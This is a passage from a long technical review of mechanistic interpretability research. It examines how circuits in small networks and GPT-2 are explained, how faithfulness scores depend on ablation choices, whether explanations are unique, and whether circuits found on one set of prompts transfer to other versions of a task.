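2. The attention heads and neurons combine these values to get the cosine and sine of the two angles added together. The rule for the cosine is cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) ≈ 0.786.
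3. Adding the angles gives 22 + 103 = 125 places, or one full turn and 12 places. The number 17 is at the same position, because 14 × 17 = 238, which is two full turns and 12 places.
4. The output layer scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and the position of the sum. The score is 1 for 17 and lower for every other number.

One frequency is not enough in practice, because some wrong answers land very close to the right one. At frequency 14, the number 25 is only one place away from 17. At frequency 35 the two are almost opposite each other, so adding the scores from several frequencies separates them:

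| Frequency | Score for 17 | Score for 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The table gives all five frequencies equal weight, whereas the trained network weights them somewhat differently.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablating frequencies rather than heads and measuring the loss, which rises as the network gives less probability to the correct answer. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 per cent, probably because the rest was left over from an earlier stage of training, when the network memorised examples instead of calculating.

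They also replaced parts of the network with formulas that supposedly described those parts. Substituting formulas for 433 of the 512 neurons raised the loss by only 3 per cent. The account implies that the output layer needs just ten quantities from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers kept only those ten, the loss halved. When they removed only those ten, it rose to 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability. These substitutions are better evidence than deletion alone, because deleting a neuron shows that it matters but not what it computes.

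Such a full account was possible because the problem was unusually easy to study. There are only 12,769 pairs of numbers, so the researchers could test every input. The network had one layer and one task, and the researchers could use the existing complete theory of modular addition to decide what to look for. Training also penalised large weights, which helped remove what the network had memorised. Even so, Nanda and colleagues reported that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they doubted that it would extend to larger models without automation.

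### Two accounts of the same networks

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) extended this work to other groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, subject to a few conditions. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form another, because doing one reordering after another has the same result as some single reordering. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer to take two reorderings, a and b, and output the combined reordering.

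A representation assigns a matrix, a square table of numbers, to each reordering so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for the combined reordering. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so the circle method is a special case. Chughtai and colleagues claimed that their networks look up the matrices for a and b, multiply them in the hidden layer, and give the highest score to the reordering whose inverse cancels the product.

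The researchers had a good deal of evidence. Two representations accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and the researchers could extract the product matrices from the hidden layer. When they removed the main product from that layer, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and concluded that it worked differently. In their account, the neurons sort reorderings into classes called cosets, such as the 24 reorderings that put object 1 in place 5. A neuron adds a number that depends on the coset of a to a number that depends on the coset of b, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined reordering puts object 1 in place 5. Together, the 25 pairings of an object with a place identify the answer without matrix multiplication.

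Each neuron passes its total through a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. On this account, a single neuron therefore cannot distinguish a total that cancelled to zero from a negative total, and the network needs extra neurons to compensate. If so, replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative numbers positive, should improve the network even though it never trained with that function. When Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, accuracy rose from 99.99 to 100 per cent and the loss fell. They also reversed the sign of the numbers from one input, which should stop them cancelling with those from the other, and accuracy dropped to zero. Reversing the signs for both inputs should preserve the cancellation, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

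Stander and colleagues argued that the matrix account did not predict the improvement, and that most of the evidence for it fitted their own account equally well. Any function that is constant on cosets is also a combination of a few representations, so removing those representations would damage the network under either account. The researchers found no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except in the simplest case, where each matrix is a single number, +1 or −1.

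Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, re-examined the same kind of network and found structure that both earlier teams had missed. The networks had learned small sets of vectors that the matrices shuffle. The main example has five vectors, evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, and the matrix for any reordering of five objects moves each vector to the position of one of the five vectors. What a neuron receives from one input depends on where one of these vectors lands, so it can take only five values, which explains the cosets. The representations appear because the matrices that shuffle the vectors belong to them.

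Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into proofs of accuracy. The proofs based on their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, while those based on the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. Their explanation is therefore the best of the three, although it may be incomplete for the other networks.

Chughtai and colleagues found a real pattern in the network and showed by ablation that it mattered. Their mistake, if Stander and colleagues are right, was to infer a computation from the pattern. Researchers can make this mistake even when they can test every input and already know the relevant mathematics, so the risk is presumably greater in a language model.

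### The evidence a single-behaviour claim needs

First, the circuit should be sufficient, and researchers should say which parts of the model they left intact when testing it. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads. When they instead ablated every MLP block after the first layer, the model's score fell from 3.56 to −1.1, meaning it preferred "John". The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only in combination with MLP blocks whose role in the task remains unexplained.

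Researchers also need to show that the circuit is necessary, but backup components can hide this. When all three name movers were ablated, backup heads took over and the score fell by only 5 per cent, which could make the name movers seem unimportant. It is safer to remove whole classes of components together and then check whether other components have changed their behaviour.

Sufficiency and necessity establish which parts matter, but the group dispute shows why each part's stated role needs a test of its own. A good test changes the information that a part supposedly carries and predicts what will happen. Wang and colleagues thought that the S-inhibition heads carried both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. They replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which one or both signals pointed to the wrong person:

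| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Score |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 3.55 |
| Name reversed | 1.77 |
| Position reversed | −0.99 |
| Both reversed | −3.16 |

Reversing both signals made "John" the more likely output, by almost as large a margin as "Mary" had before. This is convincing evidence about what the heads contribute, and it shows that position matters more than the name.

The evidence for other roles in the same circuit is uneven. The name movers passed a direct test of copying. When the researchers simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five outputs over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. The evidence for the duplicate token heads is less specific. They attend to repeated tokens in random text. Wang and colleagues also replaced the outputs of these heads and the induction heads together, using outputs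 from sentences with a different position signal. This lowered the score by at least 88 per cent as much as the same change to the S-inhibition heads did. The result suggests that the two classes jointly supply the position signal, but it does not show what each contributes. Wang and colleagues say they lacked the time to check directly whether the duplicate token heads copy positions. One faithfulness score for the whole circuit does not show these differences, so researchers should report the evidence for each role separately.

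Finally, an explanation should predict the model's errors. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, it should make more errors when the other name is repeated as well. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last one, and the model then ranked the wrong name above the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors.

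This prediction succeeded, but it was not very demanding. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit. The circuit also did not tell them which 23.4 per cent of the sentences the model would get wrong. Ordinary prompts leave plenty of errors to explain too, and an average score gives little information about failures on individual prompts. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small completed 79.7 per cent of indirect-object prompts correctly. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of prompts. The later figure is probably lower because that study counted any other word as an error.

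The modular addition network makes almost no errors, so there are few errors to predict. But the explanation also implies how strongly the network should favour each wrong answer, and the formula accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in all the logits. This is a reasonable substitute for predicting errors here.

### Do the findings replicate?

Researchers can repeat an analysis on the same network, or train a new network and check whether it learns the same thing. The explanation of modular addition has done fairly well on the second test. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks from different random starting points. All four used the circle method, but the details of the circuit differed. They used three or four frequencies instead of five, and the frequencies varied from one network to the next.

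Changing the training set-up can make a bigger difference. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that earlier studies found qualitatively different mechanisms under different training settings, and proposes a single, more abstract algorithm to cover them. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied a simpler network without attention heads and again found that it used waves of several frequencies. The general idea seems secure, but how far these networks share the same mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes it.

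The indirect-object circuit has had a less direct test. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads that directly affected the output. However, some of these heads did not attend to the two names, so their roles may differ from those in GPT-2 small.

Repeating the original experiments can be difficult. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, used AI agents to check 30 interpretability projects by running their code. Ten were AI agents' replications of published work, ten were open-ended projects by AI agents, and ten were code repositories written by people. Over 90 per cent had at least one problem with reproducibility, and 80 per cent had inconsistencies in their claims, plans or results.

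A project failed if any of three automated checks found a single problem, and many of the problems were missing packages or code that would not run, so these figures don't mean that 90 per cent of the findings were false. Only a third of the projects were people's own work. In one more informative case, an AI agent had looked for the circuit that a model uses to produce acronyms. The rerun found overlapping components but a score of 0.72 instead of 0.66. The agent had calculated its score on only some of the examples. In this case, the circuit's location was more reproducible than its score.

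AI agents could make replication much easier, but famous circuits are a poor test of their work. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, that lists the main classes of heads in the indirect-object circuit and identifies individual heads by number. The answer credits Anthropic with the discovery, although Wang and most coauthors worked at Redwood Research. An agent that has read about a circuit can report the expected result without having found it, so its agreement with the original paper is weak evidence unless its experiments support the result.

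## Can the usual causal tests tell a better circuit from a worse one?

Researchers usually choose between candidate circuits by comparing their faithfulness scores, which makes sense only if the better circuit scores higher. Sometimes it doesn't, partly because the score depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the components outside the circuit. Quite different explanations of one network can also get perfect scores, and then the usual tests can't be used to choose between them.

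### What replaces the missing signals

The three common substitutes for a component's output remove different information. Zeros remove everything the component contributes, while an average over many prompts removes only what varies between them. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit with averages, so it explains only which name the model ranks higher. To pass a test with zeros, the circuit would also need the components that detect that a name should come next.

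Resampling, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt, also keeps what the prompts have in common, but it can add misleading information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders give an example in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*. The model had to name which of three sports a famous athlete plays. When the researchers replaced every component's output with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they used outputs from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it was never right, because those outputs pointed to the other sport.

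In the original test, the indirect-object circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name. Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit in other reasonable ways and got scores from below 0 to above 100 per cent. Resampling lowered the score, and so did ablating at every word position instead of only those Wang and colleagues had specified. Removing connections instead of whole heads raised it.

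The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the model scores the correct name 4.0 higher than the wrong one on one prompt and 0.1 higher on another, while the circuit scores it 3.0 and 0.5 higher. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 85 per cent. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75 and 500 per cent, which average about 288 per cent. Wang and colleagues divided the averages, which gave the lower figure on their data too. Some of their prompts gave tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

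The choice of ablation can also change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues studied a small network made with Tracr, a tool that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The network calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections supplies only the position of each letter, which is the same for every input. Resampling that connection changes nothing, so the correct circuit under resampling can leave it out. Replacing its output with zeros would erase the positions, so the correct circuit under zero ablation must include it. Earlier researchers had searched for circuits using resampling but judged the results against the correct circuit for zero ablation. All three of their search methods appeared to make mistakes, but all three were perfect when judged against the correct circuit for resampling.

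Miller and colleagues also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. If one paper reports a score of 0.87 and another reports 0.80, the difference is therefore little evidence about which circuit is better.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned sufficiency, necessity and minimality into three strict statistical tests:

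1. Equivalence tests sufficiency. The circuit should outscore the full model on about half the examples, so that |P(circuit outscores model) − 1/2| is below a small tolerance.
2. Independence tests necessity. After the researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
3. Minimality requires every connection in the circuit to matter. The researchers add a random path to the circuit, measure how much the score changes when they remove one of its connections, and use this as the standard for an irrelevant connection.

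They applied the tests to two Tracr networks and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year span | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed all of these tests are among the best known in the field, but the tests are unusually strict. A circuit fails the equivalence test if it falls slightly short of the model on every example, but passes if it is far above the model on half the examples and far below it on the rest. Passing is also weaker evidence than failing, because each test assumes that the circuit is ideal until the data show otherwise, and a small sample may not reveal a flaw. Shi and colleagues also devised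 more lenient tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and concluded that the published circuits were far from random. But removing a fifth of the connections from two of them had little effect on how well they matched the model.

### Ranking circuits of the same size

If most circuits are imperfect, a useful score should at least rank them correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested this on 14 tasks. Four have published circuits in trained transformers: indirect objects, year spans (usually called Greater-Than), Python documentation and acronyms. The other ten come from InterpBench, a collection of small networks with known mechanisms.

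The researchers made circuits for comparison by editing the known ones, so they didn't have to rely on a search method. Each edit replaced some of the known circuit's connections with the same number from elsewhere in the network. For the acronyms task, they swapped heads instead. The edits ranged from one connection to 75 per cent of the circuit, usually with 30 random versions at each level. All the circuits for a task were therefore the same size, so none had an advantage from containing more of the network.

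They measured each circuit in two ways. Faithfulness, F, was how closely the circuit's probabilities matched the full model's on 100 prompts. Held-out behaviour, Q, was how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 100 other prompts, including the model's mistakes. For Greater-Than, Q instead counted how often the circuit chose a later year. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the one with the lower Q, faithfulness misranks the pair when

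Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Resampling misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits on the four tasks with published circuits, and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on the others. Zeros were usually much worse. On Greater-Than, they misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs, compared with 4.4 per cent for resampling. In the pairs that zeros misranked, the circuit with the higher score had a Q that was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Averages are not always safer than zeros. In comparisons of the published indirect-object circuit with its edited versions, averages misranked 33.9 per cent of pairs and zeros only 3.9 per cent.

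Random edits may produce circuits that no researcher would seriously consider. Geng and colleagues therefore also ran four search methods, 30 times each on every task. Three were EAP, EAP-IG and ACDC, and the fourth was Edge-SP, which learns by training which connections to keep. They compared only circuits of the same size from the same method. On the four tasks with published circuits, the percentages of misranked pairs were:

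| Search method | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

EAP-IG has the highest rate under resampling, even though its circuits matched the model's answers on the indirect-object task 98 per cent of the time on average, compared with 90 per cent for EAP. When nearly all the candidates are good, the differences between them are small, so the score is presumably more likely to put them in the wrong order.

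Using a different score didn't help much. Under resampling, the score based on logits misranked 16.4 per cent of the pairs and the one based on probabilities 17.6 per cent, compared with 18.0 per cent for the main score. Across the three ablations, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, so agreement between scores does not guarantee a correct ranking. Success on a known circuit doesn't guarantee one either. On one InterpBench task, faithfulness never ranked an edited circuit above the known one, yet under zero ablation it misranked 18.2 per cent of the pairs of edited circuits.

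### Is the yardstick any better?

These results are evidence against faithfulness only if Q is better at identifying the worse circuit. But computing Q also requires an ablation, because a circuit cannot produce an answer until the experimenter supplies the missing inputs. Geng and colleagues always used resampling for Q.

This makes the results for zero ablation much less conclusive. As the Tracr example shows, zero ablation and resampling can require different circuits. An edited circuit might do well under zero ablation because it includes components that recognise that a year should come next, an ability Q does not test. The rise to 53.4 per cent therefore shows that the two ablations rank circuits very differently, but not that zero ablation ranks them wrongly. The resampling results don't have this problem, because F and Q both use resampling there.

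F and Q can also disagree because F compares probabilities and Q compares only answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.55 and "John" 0.45. One circuit gives 0.95 and 0.05, and a second gives 0.48 and 0.52. The first has the right answer, but its divergence from the model is 0.69 on the measure that Geng and colleagues use, where zero is a perfect match. The second has the wrong answer but a divergence of 0.01, so F rates it higher. Calling that a mistake assumes that the answer matters more than the probabilities, which is reasonable for some purposes and not for others.

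Most of the misranked pairs also differed little in Q. Among those from the search methods, again with resampling and published circuits, the median difference was 0.67 percentage points. For most tasks, Q came from 100 prompts with three substitutions each, so the median difference amounts to two answers out of 300. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs differed by five points or more, and a new set of prompts might well reverse many of the others. But Q does detect serious damage. Replacing a fifth of the indirect-object circuit's connections lowered it from 99 to 66 per cent on average. It therefore seems fair to treat the few large misrankings as real failures of the score and many of the small ones as ties.

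Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to what they call context distortion. Ablation changes the inputs to the circuit's own components, which may then compute something they would not compute in the intact model. A circuit can score well because its components happen to work with the substituted signals. To test this, the researchers selected 100 pairs in which Q differed by at least half a point and the score ranked the circuits wrongly on both sets of prompts. They restored the intact model's signals at some connections outside the circuits and left the rest of the ablation in place. In 96 of the 100 pairs, they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the possible groups of connections was enough.

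This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the missing signals, but weaker evidence that restoring them corrected a distortion. The researchers tried up to 50 random sets of connections for each pair and did not check how often the same search would reverse a correct ranking. They also acknowledge that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself. Q measures only behaviour, so even a circuit with a perfect Q may not be the mechanism the model uses.

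### Several explanations with perfect scores

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can identify a unique explanation even in a network small enough to search exhaustively. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests.

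The main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It computes XOR, so the output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. An exhaustive search of the network's possible circuits found 85 that always gave the right answer.

They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate, depending on which levels of activity count as "on". Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if "on" means anything above 0.5, and an AND gate if it means anything above 1.5. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as the later neurons have interpretations that fit it. The 85 circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 altogether.

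Starting from an algorithm did not solve the problem. The researchers took two algorithms for computing XOR and searched for neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps, using patching tests similar to the one for the carried 1 in addition. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and their steps could be matched to neurons in 159 ways.

The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that does nothing, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few chances to fail. In line with this, networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up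 study, also found more equivalent circuits in networks with larger hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparse networks were only weakly associated with unique circuits.

Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are very unlike language models, but later work suggests that language models have the same problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports structurally different circuits with the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested small groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative groups were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when its confidence was high. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that reasonable changes to the analysis produced circuits that were not functionally interchangeable.

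Choosing the smallest circuit may not help either, as a tiny example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows. Components A and B each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A alone reproduces every output, and so does B alone. The two circuits are equally faithful and equally small, but both are incomplete. Setting one component to 0 while the input is 1 reveals what is missing:

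| Change | Full network's output | Predicted from A alone | Predicted from B alone | Predicted from A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both components makes the right prediction each time, although it is larger and no more faithful. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion relies on the same idea.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

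Méloux and colleagues offer two responses. The first is to accept several explanations as long as each helps people predict or control the model. For example, critics of one search method argued that it could succeed by activating pathways that are normally dormant. Defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations still helped people predict and manipulate the model.

The second response is to demand uniqueness and adopt stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state of the network and to give a causal reason for each component it leaves out. They also suggest combining several kinds of evidence. Even these measures may not produce a unique answer. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe different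 underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results.

Different interpretations of a circuit can be compatible. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that one circuit must have several interpretations, because people can describe it at different levels of abstraction. For example, "the head copies a name" and a formula for the head's output can both be true. But the explanations "A alone" and "B alone" imply different results from removing A, so they cannot both be complete.

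In practice, the two responses lead to much the same experiments. Anyone who wants to control the network with A and B needs to know what happens when they change A, and finding out rules out some of the rival explanations. It seems reasonable to insist on uniqueness only to this extent, and to accept explanations that make the same predictions about every change that matters for the purpose at hand.

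### What a high score supports

A high faithfulness score shows that a circuit is enough to reproduce the model's average behaviour on particular prompts when everything outside the circuit is replaced in a particular way. For a broad claim, such as that one set of heads performs ten tasks, high scores on all ten show that the heads are sufficient for each task, but not that they do the same thing every time or matter more to these tasks than to others.

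Broad claims based on overlap between separately discovered circuits are even less secure. If many circuits would pass the tests for each task, the overlap depends partly on which ones the search happened to find, so two tasks might appear to share a mechanism, or not to, by chance. Researchers should repeat the search, collect several circuits that score about equally well, and report how much the overlap varies.

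For a deep claim, the score is evidence that the explanation includes enough of the right parts, but it is almost no evidence that those parts play the roles assigned to them. The roles need separate tests, such as Stander and colleagues' reversal of signs. An explanation that has passed such a test is worth keeping even if another circuit, with untested roles, scores 0.02 higher.

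## Does a circuit found on one set of prompts explain the whole behaviour?

A faithfulness score applies only to the prompts used to calculate it, yet researchers usually present the circuit as an explanation of the whole task. The first attempts to check this used the indirect-object circuit, which finds the right name by avoiding the repeated one. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), researchers repeated the other name as well, so the procedure Wang and colleagues had described should have failed. The full model got worse, but the circuit still scored well and so outperformed the model it was supposed to explain. Most of the circuit's heads behaved almost as before. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked at the worst cases among prompts of the original kind. On some of them, including sentences with a romantic context, the circuit's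 output was very different from the model's. A circuit for completing Python documentation had the same problem.

A circuit may fail on some prompts either because the search missed part of the mechanism or because the model uses a different mechanism for those prompts. In the second case, no single circuit would be the right explanation of how the model does the task.

### Transfer between versions of a task

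Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, checked for the second possibility by finding a circuit on one version of a task and testing it on another. They made 32 versions of four tasks: identifying indirect objects, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists which item is in which box, and the model has to name the item in one of them, as in "The coin is in box F, the apple is in box B. Box F contains the". They compared versions that differed in one respect, such as the number of items, the phrasing, or whether the people had names or were called "Person X" and "Person Y".

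To test whether a circuit found on version A transfers to version B, they compared it with the circuit found on B itself:

shortfall = (faithfulness of B's circuit on B) − (faithfulness of A's circuit on B)

The transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than chance differences between sets of test prompts would explain, typically about 0.06. Every circuit contained 5 per cent of the model's connections. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama-3.1 8B, the 136 pairs of versions gave these results:

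| Task | Transfer both ways | Transfer one way | No transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred both ways, but entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the overall result mostly reflects that task. The pairs also overlap, because each version can appear in several pairs. For example, eight versions that asked about the first to the eighth item in a list produced 28 pairs for each of two models.

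One of the largest failures came from these lists. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the eighth. Rai and colleagues' full results give the first-item circuit 0.80 on its own prompts, so it fell from 0.80 to 0.27, not from 0.93 as they describe. It still scored 0.68 on the seventh item, so most of the fall came at the end of the list. The eighth-item circuit did better on questions about the first item than the first-item circuit did.

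Such one-way transfer is hard to interpret because the eighth-item circuit might contain everything the model needs for the first item and something more, or the model might answer the two questions with different mechanisms that share some parts. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the seven pairs with no transfer in either direction as their best evidence of different mechanisms. Three of these pairs, one in each model, came from replacing names with letters in the indirect-object sentences. In GPT-2, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit.

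Some of the other failures were much narrower. In Qwen, the eighth-item circuit scored 0.92 on the fourth item, and the fourth item's own circuit scored 0.98. That gap was barely outside the allowance for chance, which covers only the choice of test prompts and not the possibility that a repeated search would have found a better or worse circuit. On ordinary indirect-object sentences in GPT-2, the circuit found on those sentences scored 0.73, while one found only on sentences that mention the subject first scored 0.85. A shortfall of 0.06 could therefore easily come from the search, although one of 0.27 is harder to explain that way.

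The criterion is also lenient because it counts only shortfalls. Qwen's circuit for eight-item lists scored 1.98 on two-item lists, where the two-item circuit scored 1.11. This counts as successful transfer even though the eight-item circuit favoured the right answer far more strongly than the model did.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

If a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts, the usual search for a circuit is unlikely to reveal it. The search estimates each connection's effect on every prompt, averages the effects and keeps the connections with the highest averages. A connection with an effect of 0.8 on half the prompts and none on the rest averages 0.4, so it ranks above a connection with an effect of 0.3 on every prompt. The averages don't show that the first connection affects only half the prompts.

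Rai and colleagues demonstrated the problem by mixing prompts from two tasks on purpose. In Llama, they searched for a circuit on addition, another on entity binding, and a third on an equal mixture of both. Faithfulness on each task was:

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

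The circuit found for each task was almost useless on the other, and the addition circuit did worse on entity binding than the fully ablated model. But the circuit found on the mixture of both tasks did at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's scores might conclude that addition and entity binding share a mechanism.

The connections in the mixed circuit suggest that the search joined parts of two mechanisms into one circuit. Of these connections, 28 per cent were in both separate circuits, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent were only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent were in neither. If the mixed prompts had led the search to a new mechanism for both tasks, many of the connections should have been new. If one existing mechanism served both tasks, the separate searches should have found largely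 the same connections, and each circuit should have worked on the other task.

Llama has roughly a million connections, so a circuit with 5 per cent of them has about 50,000. One task may need far fewer, so the mixed circuit had plenty of room for both tasks. The shares don't prove that each connection serves only the task whose circuit contained it. A more direct test would remove the 55 per cent found only in the entity-binding circuit and check whether the mixed circuit could still add.

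The result held in all ten combinations of model and tasks tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine tested with EAP, which estimates effects less accurately. One exception was addition with entity binding in Llama, where the EAP circuit from the mixture scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The tasks did not have to be mixed in equal proportions. In GPT-2, indirect-object sentences needed to make up only 30 per cent of a mixture with repeated sequences for the circuit to reach 88 per cent of the faithfulness of one found on those sentences alone.

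This is the conjunction problem in practice. Researchers may run into it without noticing when they collect varied prompts for what they believe is one task, so using more varied prompts is not enough to make an explanation broader.

### Grouping the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose to group the prompts before searching for circuits, a procedure they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

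1. Estimate the effect of every connection on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, list the connections with the largest effects, stopping when the list accounts for 99 per cent of the total.
3. Use a standard clustering method to put prompts with similar lists into the same group.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The prompts may fall into groups that no researcher had thought of. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives independent evidence that they form groups of some kind. It describes a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt that the model completed correctly, and these circuits clustered by prompt format.

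On a mixture of indirect-object and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2, the method made seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. Separating versions of the same task was harder. When the method determined the number of groups, it typically split two or three versions into ten groups, so the researchers had to fix the number in advance.

With that help, the method did well on the seven pairs that had not transferred in either direction. All the indirect-object prompts, and 87 to 99 per cent of the entity-binding prompts, fell into groups dominated by one version, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random assignment. But the circuits found on these groups clearly divided the two versions between them in only four of the seven cases, and circuits found on random groups did so in two. For pairs that transferred in at least one direction, the method was not consistently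 better than random grouping.

Rai and colleagues treat the groups as hypotheses about the mechanisms. This seems right because the method groups prompts by which connections matter, and different connections can carry out the same computation.

### Different circuits, one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports an experiment on this possibility. Makou and colleagues gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a simple copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model must produce the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in the models' training text. For each model, they ran ACDC on fresh prompts three times for each of four frequency bands and for a mixture of all four, which produced 75 circuits.

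The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average overlap of only 0.37, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In every model above 70 million parameters, the circuits for rare words were also larger than those for common words.

Yet the circuits transferred well. On average, a circuit lost only two or three percentage points of accuracy when the researchers tested it on another band. They also started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found for only one band. If these extra connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly with their own band. In the largest model they raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, so 97 per cent of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model, 81 per cent did.

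Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but not in what they compute. They think it happens because the model has several routes for the same information. ACDC removes connections one at a time, and a small difference between prompts can decide which route it keeps. Repeated searches on a single band also found different circuits. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three circuits for a band, but each circuit worked about as well on the other searches' prompts as on its own.

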